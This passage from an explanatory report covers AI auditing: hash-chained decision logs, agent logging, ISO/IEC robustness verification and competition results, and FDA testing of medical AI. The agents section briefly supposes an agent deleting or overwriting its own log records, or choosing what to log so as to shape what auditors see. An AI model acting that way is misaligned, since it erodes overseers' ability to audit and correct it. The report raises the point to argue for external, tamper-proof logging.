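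1. The software writes record *r*<sub>1</sub> and computes its hash, *h*<sub>1</sub> = H(*r*<sub>1</sub>).
2. It writes record *r*<sub>2</sub> and computes *h*<sub>2</sub> = H(*r*<sub>2</sub>, *h*<sub>1</sub>).
3. It continues in the same way, with *h*<sub>*n*</sub> = H(*r*<sub>*n*</sub>, *h*<sub>*n*−1</sub>), so that every hash depends on all earlier records.
4. Each evening, the bank sends the latest hash to the regulator or another outsider, who stores it with the date.
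5. An auditor who later receives the log recomputes the whole chain and compares the result with the outsider's copy.

Suppose the disputed refusal is record 2 of 1,000 on that day, and the software had recommended approval with a score of 612. After the complaint, someone at the bank changes the score in the record to 587 to hide the loan officer's mistake. If they change nothing else, *h*<sub>2</sub> no longer matches the record. A more careful forger recomputes *h*<sub>2</sub> and all 998 hashes after it, which makes the log consistent again, but its final hash differs from the one the regulator received that evening.

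The outside copy is essential because whoever controls the entire chain can rebuild it. The copy protects earlier records only from changes made after it is sent, so the bank could still alter a record at noon and send a matching hash that evening.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never logged. If the software crashes while processing an application and writes nothing, the next application becomes the next record, and the chain is still valid, with no gap for an auditor to find. A chain also doesn't help if a record was false from the start, since the hash then protects the false version.

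To find missing records, an auditor needs a source independent of the log. If the bank's website issued 1,003 application numbers in a day and the log contains 1,000 decisions, the bank has three cases to explain. This check works because loan applications leave traces in other systems, but if the AI system fails to warn about unusual input, that failure may leave no trace.

### Agents that call other software

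AI agents make reconstruction harder because they work through a task in several steps and call other software. In the bank's case, an agent might request a credit report, run an affordability calculator, pass the payslips to another model and draft the refusal letter. Four companies might then hold parts of the record.

ISO/IEC's 2025 draft lists handoffs of decisions between AI systems and the coordination of several models as sources of log data. Logging functions must make it possible to connect related events, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. The 2026 European draft has a separate clause for remote biometric identification but none for agents.

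For the bank's agent, a useful log would attach one identifier for the whole task to every call. Without it, the regulator has to match entries by time, and if the credit bureau's clock runs two seconds slow, the bureau's reply can appear to precede the request. For each call, the log should also record the name and version of the software, what the agent sent and what came back. The reply matters most because the regulator cannot obtain it again by repeating the request. If the request is repeated in November, the bureau will return the credit file as it stands in November.

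An agent with permission to run commands on the bank's computers may also be able to delete or overwrite log records, by mistake or otherwise. The ISO/IEC draft allows the logging component to be an external system, which is the safer design for agents, provided that the agent has no permission to change the stored records. The draft's introduction leaves open whether AI systems can adjust their own logging as conditions change or people have to do it. An agent that chose what to log would determine which of its actions an auditor could examine.

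### Logs full of personal data

Data protection law restricts the same fields that are needed to reconstruct a refusal. The bank's log contains the applicant's income, debts and spending, and EU law allows the bank to keep such data no longer than necessary. A long retention period protects an applicant who discovers discrimination two years later, but it also exposes two years of bank statements to anyone who breaks into the log. The ISO/IEC draft requires the technical documentation to justify constraints related to privacy, and it mentions removing details that identify people. But removing too many of these details would stop the regulator from finding case 5512.

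Testing for bias makes the conflict worse. In one of AESIA's examples, the log of a system that recommends employees for promotion should include alerts when the system frequently favours one gender or ethnicity. To produce such an alert, someone has to hold data on gender and ethnicity.

Deletion also breaks the hash chain. If the bank erases record 2, nobody can recompute *h*<sub>2</sub>, and the check fails. The usual solution is to store the personal data separately and put only its hash in the chained record. The bank can then delete the data and leave the chain intact. It should add a long random number to the data before hashing, because a credit score has only a few hundred possible values and anyone could otherwise try them all until one produced the right hash. The bank deletes this number along with the data. Auditors can still use the log to confirm that the bank made a decision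 on case 5512 in March, but they can no longer use it to find out why.

### No common format and no test of completeness

Two providers could follow both drafts and still produce logs that no single program can read. The ISO/IEC draft assumes no fixed structure for the logging component, and entries can be anything from structured data to free-form material such as screenshots. An annex contains an information model, but only as an example. Each provider must document the structure it uses, so an authority can learn to read any one log. But the authority would have to learn a new structure for each provider, and to compare refusals across ten banks, it would first have to convert ten formats.

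A flexible log format has advantages, since an insulin pump and a credit model have little in common. But a few shared fields would suit both: case number, time, model version, input reference, output and human action. An authority could then write one tool to check those fields.

Neither draft has a clause on testing whether a log is complete. An auditor could improvise a test by feeding the system known events, such as 100 loan applications that include ten with unusual inputs, five that a loan officer overrides and one during which the auditor cuts the connection to the language model. All of these events should appear in the log. The auditor could then draw 300 real decisions at random from the bank's list of applications and give the logs to a colleague who knows nothing else about the cases. If the colleague can establish the version and the purpose in all 300, the auditor can claim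 with about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of decisions are untraceable. Both parts of the test would miss an unlogged type of event that the auditor did not think to provoke and that does not affect individual decisions.

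## Testing whether a neural network stays stable when its inputs change

A typing error or a speck of dirt on a camera may be enough to change an AI system's decision. Logs can be used to identify which version of the system made a decision, but not whether a slightly different input would have changed it. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand such changes to an appropriate degree. Until the European robustness standard is ready, testers can use the international ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI.

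Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), surveys the available methods. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), explains how to use mathematical proof. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical methods. In June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed Part 3 as under development, although voting on the draft had closed. The European committee JTC 21 collaborated on Part 2, but Part 2 carries no presumption of conformity.

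In Part 1, ISO/IEC distinguishes robustness from stability, which means only that the output stays the same when the input changes. A network that labels every picture "car" is stable but useless, so a stability test can supplement an accuracy test but not replace it.

### One input and its neighbours

Most stability tests start from a single input, such as a photograph of a stop sign that the network labels correctly. Let *f* be the network, *x* the photograph and ε a small distance. The network is locally robust at *x* if

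*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε

In words, the label stays the same for every input within distance ε of the original. A common measure of distance is the largest change in any single value. Digital images usually store brightness in 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 lets every value move up or down by one level, which nobody would notice. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three per pixel, and about 3<sup>3072</sup> (or 10<sup>1466</sup>) different images lie within that distance.

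A robustness result for one photograph doesn't extend to others. Global robustness would cover all possible inputs, but it first requires a definition of which inputs are valid. ISO/IEC considers defining them feasible when each input has a meaning, as in systems that prevent aircraft collisions, and harder when it has none, as with single pixels.

Testers therefore often repeat the local test on many samples. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose labels a verification program can prove stable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between such programs. One network in the contest, trained to tolerate changes of two brightness levels, has an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. For a network of the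 same type trained to tolerate eight levels, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. A provider that advertises a large ε may therefore be selling a less accurate product.

### Attacks can find failures but not rule them out

The test that takes the least computation is to change the input and look at the output. Random changes are easy to make, but an attack finds failures faster. A common attack, projected gradient descent, uses the network's weights to calculate which small change to each pixel would most lower the network's score for the correct label. It makes those changes, pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than a set limit, ε, from the original, and repeats. For one benchmark in the competition, this attack ran for 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points.

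If the label changes, the tester has a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. If it never changes, either the network is stable or the search missed a counterexample. The competition included 60 problems, some with counterexamples that the designers had made hard for standard attacks to find. The overall winner found 45 counterexamples, but two of the seven programs with results on these problems found none. An auditor who relied on either of those two could have reported "no failures found" in all 45 cases.

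Random tests also cannot show that a network is stable under every change. If 300 random changes cause no failure, that supports only the claim that fewer than 1% of such changes would cause one, and an attacker needs to find only one that does.

Researchers often call tests with modified data empirical, but ISO/IEC treats them as statistical. It reserves "empirical" for field trials, benchmarking and other methods that involve observation and expert judgement. An audit report that cites "empirical evidence of robustness" should therefore describe what the testers did.

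### Proving a bound by hand

Formal verification uses a calculation that covers all the neighbouring inputs at once, instead of searching among them. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value.

Take a toy network that reads two sensors, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and reports "safe" if its score is above zero. It has two neurons:

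- *h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)
- *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)
- score = *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> − 0.4

ReLU is a standard component that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If the sensors read 0.6 and 0.4, the neurons give 1.0 and 0.2. The score is 0.4, and the network reports "safe". Now suppose each sensor may be wrong by up to 0.05:

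1. The first reading lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and the second between 0.35 and 0.45.
2. Their sum lies between 0.90 and 1.10, and their difference between 0.10 and 0.30. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing.
3. The lowest possible score combines the smallest *h*<sub>1</sub> with the largest *h*<sub>2</sub>: 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.4 = 0.20.

The score cannot fall below 0.20, so the network reports "safe" for every pair of readings in the range. Larger sensor errors give different results:

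| Sensor error (ε) | *h*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>2</sub> | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.60 | Proof |
| 0.12 | 0.76 to 1.24 | 0 to 0.44 | −0.08 to 0.84 | Inconclusive |
| 0.25 | 0.50 to 1.50 | 0 to 0.70 | −0.60 to 1.10 | Counterexample: readings of 0.60 and 0.15 give a score of −0.10 |

ISO/IEC lists these three outcomes for formal methods. For an error of 0.25, the ranges alone would also be inconclusive, and a specific pair of readings is needed to settle the question.

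The network is stable for an error of 0.12, but the calculation is too crude to prove it. The score of −0.08 requires the first sensor to read 0.48 in one neuron and 0.72 in the other at the same time. A verifier can reduce this problem by splitting the range, a strategy called branch and bound. If it treats first readings from 0.48 to 0.60 and from 0.60 to 0.72 as separate cases, the lowest score is 0.04 in each, and the two proofs together cover the whole range. Each round of splitting can double the number of cases, so 20 rounds can produce more than a million.

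Another remedy is to pass formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. When both neurons are positive, *x*<sub>1</sub> cancels out and the score equals 2*x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.4. For an error of 0.05, this formula gives a minimum score of 0.30, compared with 0.20 from plain ranges. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best programs combine such bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors.

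### A guarantee with stated confidence

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network. The tester makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each and counts the labels that the network returns. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the smoothed system's answer is the most frequent label. Let *p* be a lower bound on the probability that the network returns this label under the noise. If *p* is above one half, the smoothed system gives the same answer for every input within a radius of

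*R* = σ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the area under a bell curve lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64.

Changing the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The formula comes from the worst case, where the winning label loses votes fastest because a straight boundary separates it from the other labels and the cloud moves directly towards that boundary. If a share *p* of the cloud lies on the winning side, the centre is σ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) away from the boundary. When the centre reaches the boundary, half the cloud lies on each side, so the winning label no longer has a majority.

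The radius here is a straight-line distance, so its meaning depends on the size of the image. For an image with 3,072 values, a radius of 0.64 allows a change of about three brightness levels in every value, or 163 levels in a single value. For an image with 150,528 values, it allows a change of less than half a level in every value. A buyer cannot compare two certified radii without knowing the image sizes and the measure of distance.

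The tester has to estimate *p* from a sample. If 300 noisy copies all get the same label, *p* is above 0.99 with 95% confidence, and σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16. If 3,000 copies all get the same label, *p* is above 0.999 and the radius is 1.55, so testing ten times as many copies extends the guarantee by only a third. At this confidence level, up to one certificate in 20 may use an estimate of *p* that is too high. A tester who certifies thousands of images would want a higher confidence level.

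An outside auditor can do all this with black-box access, whereas formal verification requires the weights. But the guarantee covers only the smoothed system, so it does not apply if the provider sells the original network without the voting. Keeping the voting means running the network hundreds or thousands of times for each decision. A network that has not trained on noisy images may also label them badly.

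Draft Part 3 includes sampling methods that estimate the probability of failure under a stated type of change. The tester compares the estimate with a maximum chosen beforehand. ISO/IEC notes that these methods are not "sound", meaning they provide no proof, but they can explore more of the input space and find counterexamples.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

In the 2026 competition, 13 programs tried to solve 3,373 problems in the main track, each consisting of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The organisers awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%). It proved that the network had the required property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property, in the other 1,182.

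The overall rate also makes the field look more capable than it is. Nearly a third of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. Without those problems, its rate is 91%. The table shows its results on selected tasks.

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
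| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Recognising 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs (VGG16 network) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but it had only 18 problems, and some of these involved changing only a single pixel. The transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, but more than a third of their problems remained unsolved. The rates also depend on how the designers chose the problems. For the transformers, they removed images that a basic method could verify easily and images for which an attack succeeded, so the 61.5% rate is not an estimate of the share of ordinary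 images that can be verified.

Programs can now verify small networks much faster and more reliably. Verifying the collision-avoidance networks originally took from seconds to days per property, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. One of them was Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, which solved 3,108 problems overall without penalties. A two-person team at Stony Brook University built it in two months, using an AI coding tool to write the code.

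Eight of the 13 programs were penalised for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, including α,β-CROWN, which was penalised once. An auditor can check a counterexample in seconds but cannot easily check a claim that none exists. One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. No program found a counterexample to these claims, but ACT had been wrong elsewhere, and the benchmark's designers warn that their problems may not expose false proofs. As a long-term remedy, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring each program to produce a proof that other software can check.

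Even a correct proof may not cover the product in use. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and providers often reduce the precision further to fit a network on a cheaper chip. In draft Part 3, ISO/IEC recommends statistical tests of whether such changes push a network past its thresholds. An auditor would need to know whether the verified and deployed files are the same.

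### Why large language models are out of reach

ISO/IEC describes formal methods as applicable to all types of neural network but acknowledges problems of scale. These problems are decisive for large language models, which are transformers. Their central operation, self-attention, combines information from different parts of the input by multiplying quantities that all depend on that input, so the uncertainties compound and the bounds quickly become loose. The competition's transformers had two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, roughly a millionth as many as a language model with 70 billion.

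Text also lacks a natural ε, because a word such as "not" cannot be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. A tester could list acceptable rewordings, but there are far too many to list in full. It is also not obvious when two long answers count as the same output.

The sentence classifiers in the competition show how researchers work around this. Their task includes recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The designers generated versions of each question with typing errors, different words or a different sentence structure. They used a language model to convert each version into a list of numbers, reduced each list to 30 values, and drew the smallest box that contained all the versions. The verifier then checked whether a small network classified every point in the box correctly.

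α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample here is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems, which is a sensible use, but it leaves the larger system unverified.

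To test the language model itself, auditors have to rely on attacks and statistical tests. They can use smoothing if the model chooses from a few fixed answers, such as "interview" or "reject", and they can define a suitable kind of random change to the text. The formula above would not apply directly because it assumes bell-curve noise added to numbers.

### Do tiny changes to pixels matter?

Fog, a worn sensor or an unfamiliar accent will cause problems for most systems more often than a change of one brightness level. If a camera turns slightly, many pixels change by far more than one level, so the new photograph lies outside the small distance ε that a proof covers, even though a person sees the same scene.

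Small perturbations are still worth testing because attackers don't limit themselves to natural changes, and a precise distance lets two testers check exactly the same claim. Sometimes the distance also has a physical meaning, as in the toy network above, where ε was the sensor error, which an engineer could take from the data sheet. One set of problems in the competition comes from Collins Aerospace and concerns networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. The properties to check include tolerance of input changes between 5% and 40%, and α,β-CROWN settled all 62 problems.

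Some researchers try to prove that a network stays stable under more realistic changes. In one benchmark, a camera moves in a room, and the verifier uses the range of values that each pixel takes. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 problems, but the camera moves only around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much less than a robot's camera would shake. Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of its 72 properties and refuted the rest, but the test is only as realistic as the generated images.

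Others test the changes they expect in use, without trying to prove stability. ISO/IEC's examples in Part 3 include power-line interference in heart recordings, background noise in speech and typing errors in text. One method measures performance on normal and altered data and compares the drop with a limit set in advance. If the limit is three percentage points, hiring software that is right about 97% of ordinary CVs and 93% of two-column ones fails. Software that falls from 60% to 59% passes, so the test also needs a minimum accuracy.

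A second method compares the outputs for the original and altered versions of each input. It is much cheaper because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. For example, an auditor can convert hundreds of CVs to a two-column layout and count how many recommendations change, without paying recruiters to judge the CVs. Part 3 also calls for tests of meaningful combinations of changes, since a system that works in fog and in darkness may fail in fog at night.

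Such tests provide more useful evidence about hiring software or a medical scanner than a proof about single brightness levels, although they prove nothing about untested cases. A proof is feasible and useful for a small control network with a few meaningful inputs.

### Starting from a claim

The choice between these methods depends on what the provider claims. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) argue that an auditor needs a specific claim before judging any evidence for it. The claim should identify the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the criterion for success. Evidence about one type of change does not carry over to every other type, so an auditor who starts from whatever test is available may get an accurate result that does not address the provider's claim.

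The researchers screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements for any method of auditing robustness. One is to define the claim, the system's boundary, the disturbances, the assumptions and any exclusions in the audit's scope. In July and August 2026, 128 researchers and practitioners rated all 43 requirements. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and 41 requirements met the study's threshold for strong support. In response to comments, the researchers added a 44th requirement, on external components and suppliers, which respondents did not rate.

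This is good evidence that people in the field accept the list, but weaker evidence that it improves audits. Only 8% of the 1,720 people invited replied, and it is easy to agree that an audit should define its scope. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the requirements in real audits.

A separate ISO/IEC series, 42119, bases the choice of tests on risk. TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, adapts ISO/IEC's general software-testing standards to AI. Testers identify the system's risks and use them to select suitable tests. The document also adds tests for data quality and for AI models, and ways to measure how much a set of tests covers. According to ISO/IEC, the draft of Part 3 gives guidance on verification and validation through formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and covers how AI components interact with the rest of the system. Other parts cover red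 teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and systems that generate text from prompts.

The provider still chooses the pass mark. ISO/IEC requires it to set thresholds before the robustness assessment and justify them in writing, but draft Part 3 contains no values. If the provider sets no threshold at the start, it can set one during development after measuring baseline performance, which makes it tempting to choose a limit the system already meets. Part 1's workflow also lets testers who miss their objective return to an earlier step and change the metrics. There can be good reasons for this, but an auditor should ask to see the failed attempts as well as the final one.

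For the hiring software, a usable claim might be that version 4.2 gives the same recommendation for at least 98% of office-job applications when the CV changes from one column to two, excluding handwritten CVs. With a random sample of 300 CVs, the 95% confidence bound supports this claim only if at most one recommendation changes. Because the claim is about the software's recommendation, the whole system needs testing, not only the neural network. If the program that extracts text from the CV reads straight across both columns, the network receives a scrambled work history. A test of the whole system could find this failure, which even a perfect proof about the network would miss.

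## Testing medical AI before and after it reaches patients

Since 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had the power to review medical devices before they go on sale, and it normally examines the evidence for an AI-enabled device before hospitals can buy it. The manufacturer must state the device's intended use, such as finding collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults, and this statement largely determines what the manufacturer has to test. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports 1,614 devices on the agency's AI list in September, which gives the FDA more AI products to learn from than any other regulator discussed so far.

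### Three routes to the market

The evidence FDA requires depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale. The table is based on *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which studied the 691 AI devices that FDA authorised between September 1995 and July 2023.

| Route | Type of device | What the manufacturer has to show | Devices |
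|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already on the market (the "predicate") | Substantial equivalence to the predicate | 668 |
| De Novo | New type, low to moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, without a predicate | 20 |
| Premarket approval | Substantial risk of injury or illness | Safety and effectiveness, under the strictest review | 3 |

For a 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer may run its software on stored scans with known diagnoses and compare the results with those of the predicate device. It does not have to test the software prospectively, on new patients as they arrive. But the comparison gives the regulator a reference point, which European authorities lack when they decide whether a level of accuracy is "appropriate".

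The weakness is that the predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier device. Lin and colleagues warn that small risks can accumulate over generations of devices. If each new product is allowed to detect two percentage points fewer collapsed lungs than its predecessor, the detection rate can fall from 90% to 80% in five generations, even though each product was "equivalent" to the last. About a third of the AI devices cleared this way descend from devices without any AI.

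### The same software in three hospitals

Two figures describe the accuracy of a device that gives a yes-or-no answer. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose software that detects collapsed lungs has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The table shows its results on X-rays from three groups of 10,000 patients.

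| | Trauma unit | General wards | Routine check-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a collapsed lung | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 | 500 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 15% | 2% |

If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of patients with the condition, the share of alarms that are correct is

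*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

As the condition becomes rarer, there are fewer correct alarms but about as many false ones, because nearly everyone is healthy and 5% of healthy people still trigger an alarm. Doctors in the trauma unit will probably find the software useful. Staff who do check-ups will find that 49 of every 50 alarms are false and will soon start to ignore them. A hospital therefore needs both figures from the manufacturer and also has to know how common the condition is among its own patients.

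Sensitivity and specificity can change between hospitals too. If collapses are mostly large in the trauma unit and small on the wards, the software may find 90% of cases in the first and far fewer in the second.

### Agreeing on the pass mark before an update

A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to FDA, which is slow for software that the manufacturer wants to retrain every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer obtain permission for specified changes in advance. FDA drafted guidance on such plans in April 2023 and finalized it in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not legally binding.

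FDA training slides list three parts: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. For the collapsed-lung software, a plan could work like this:

1. The manufacturer describes the modification. It wants to retrain the software on images from a new make of portable scanner, without changing the intended use.
2. It writes the protocol, which covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updates, as Yoo (2025) explains. It will collect 2,000 X-rays from the new scanner at eight hospitals, keep them out of the training data and have three radiologists establish each diagnosis.
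3. The protocol also sets acceptance criteria, or pass marks. On the new scanner, sensitivity must reach 88% and specificity 94%. On the old scanners, neither may fall by more than one percentage point.
4. The manufacturer assesses the impact. The retrained software should find more collapsed lungs on portable scans but might do worse on other images, which is why the protocol includes a test on the old scanners.
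5. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once authorised, the plan becomes one of the device's technological characteristics.
6. A year later, the manufacturer retrains the software and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. If it fails, or if the manufacturer also wants to cover children, the plan gives no permission.

Under this procedure, an outside authority sees the pass mark before anyone knows the result, a safeguard missing from the European rules for hiring software. The procedure still relies on the manufacturer to run the test honestly. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an inferior version will pass by luck. If each inferior version has a 5% chance of passing, a manufacturer that tries ten has a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A good protocol would limit the number of attempts or require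 new test images for each.

### What the public files leave out

FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind each authorisation. Lin and colleagues recorded what the 691 summaries contained, and the gaps are large.

| Information | Summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 47% |
| Sample size | 53% |
| Sensitivity | 76% |
| Specificity | 78% |
| Assessment of bias, such as results by sex or age | 91% |
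| Demographic characteristics of the patients | 96% |

A figure missing from the summary may still be in the confidential submission, so the study does not show that the FDA decided without it. But hospitals see only the summary, and if it omits sensitivity and specificity, they cannot work out how many of their alarms would be false.

Where the summaries give a sample size, the median is 300. If 30 of those 300 patients have a collapsed lung and the software finds 27, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. Results for older women or for patients with a second lung disease would be based on only a few cases. The share of devices with a reported bias assessment rose from 3% of those cleared before 2021 to 19% of those cleared from 2021 onwards, while the share with a reported safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

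Published research fills only part of the gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* examined 545 validation studies of radiology AI products on the market. Only 77 reported both results for demographic subgroups and the number of patients in each.

Evidence that devices improve patients' health is rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to registered clinical trials. Twelve had published results in peer-reviewed journals, and three had trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. The researchers found the trials through links on FDA's summary pages, so they will have missed any that those pages do not mention. The true numbers are probably higher,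 but they would have to be many times higher for such evidence to be common.

### What recalls reveal

Recalls are one indication of whether weak testing before release lets bad products through. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recall events. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

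Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among 903 devices, most of which must also be in Lee's sample. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But the recall rate was also higher for products that combine software with hardware (12.1%) than for standalone software (2.1%). After the researchers adjusted for this and other characteristics, the link between evidence and recalls became uncertain. Devices whose files gave no information about a clinical study had 1.39 times the hazard of recall of those with a study, but the 95% credible interval, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware.

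Recalls are also a poor measure of how well the AI works. Lin and colleagues list one recall for lubricating grease that showed up on head scans and another for a cracked probe handle. Software that gradually misses more collapsed lungs may never be recalled, because nobody notices.

### What a large trial adds

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported reading of their mammograms or the usual reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported that radiologists in the trial detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

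Random assignment makes the two groups of women comparable, and the trial measured how well radiologists performed when working with the software. A test on stored images measures only the software, so it cannot show whether doctors dismiss correct alarms or trust false ones.

In this trial, cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Detection is only a step towards better health, and Abulibdeh and colleagues would class sensitivity as a surrogate for better health. A hospital with different patients or scanners would have to check that the results apply there. Trials also take years, so the manufacturer may have replaced the tested version by the time the results appear, and demanding a trial for every update is unrealistic. It would be more practical to run a trial for the first version and test later versions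 under a change control plan.

### Noticing drift without knowing the diagnosis

After a device is released, new scanners, different patients or changed treatment guidelines can alter its performance. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that tests on stored data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how devices behave under such conditions. Hospitals can combine several checks, though each misses some problems.

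| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare current patients and scans with those in the original test | A new scanner, older patients | Whether accuracy has changed |
| Track the share of patients flagged | Sudden changes in output | The cause of the change |
| Rerun the software on a fixed set of images | An altered model | Changes in the hospital's patients |
| Have doctors review a random sample of cases | False alarms and missed cases | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |
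| Compare outputs with later diagnoses | Cases that everyone missed at first | Patients who never come back |

In the trauma unit above, the software flags 13.5% of patients. Suppose that figure rises to 18% after the unit buys a new scanner. The new images might have reduced the software's specificity from 95% to 90%. Or the scanner might have had no effect, and the share of patients with collapsed lungs might have risen from 10% to about 15%. The alarm rate is the same in both cases, but doctors can tell them apart by reviewing 100 alarms, because about 50 will be correct in the first case and about 76 in the second.

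Missed cases are harder to find. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, the software misses 300 patients instead of 100, and they are scattered among nearly 9,000 unflagged X-rays. A random sample of 100 unflagged X-rays would contain about three missed cases on average, compared with one before. About 11% of samples would contain three or more even if sensitivity had not fallen, so the hospital would need to review several hundred X-rays to be reasonably sure that it had. On general wards, where the condition is ten times rarer, the hospital would need to review thousands.

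A CT scan can show within the hour whether a patient has a collapsed lung, but a breast cancer that screening missed may surface only a year or two later, perhaps at another hospital. A hospital that waits for these cases to check the software will discover the drift long after it began. Sometimes the hospital never learns the true answer. If software warns of sepsis and doctors treat the patient in time, the patient may never develop it, and a correct warning will look like a false alarm. Comparing the software's output with the radiologist's report is quicker, but if the radiologist saw the output first, the report may repeat the software's mistake.

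Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that many questions remain about who is responsible for catching a decline in an AI tool's performance. She thinks vendors should keep their products working well and says that this is "not always happening". Academic medical centres like hers examine AI tools closely, she said. Smaller hospitals are less likely to have the staff to do so. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool used in more than half of US hospitals, which failed to identify 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital.

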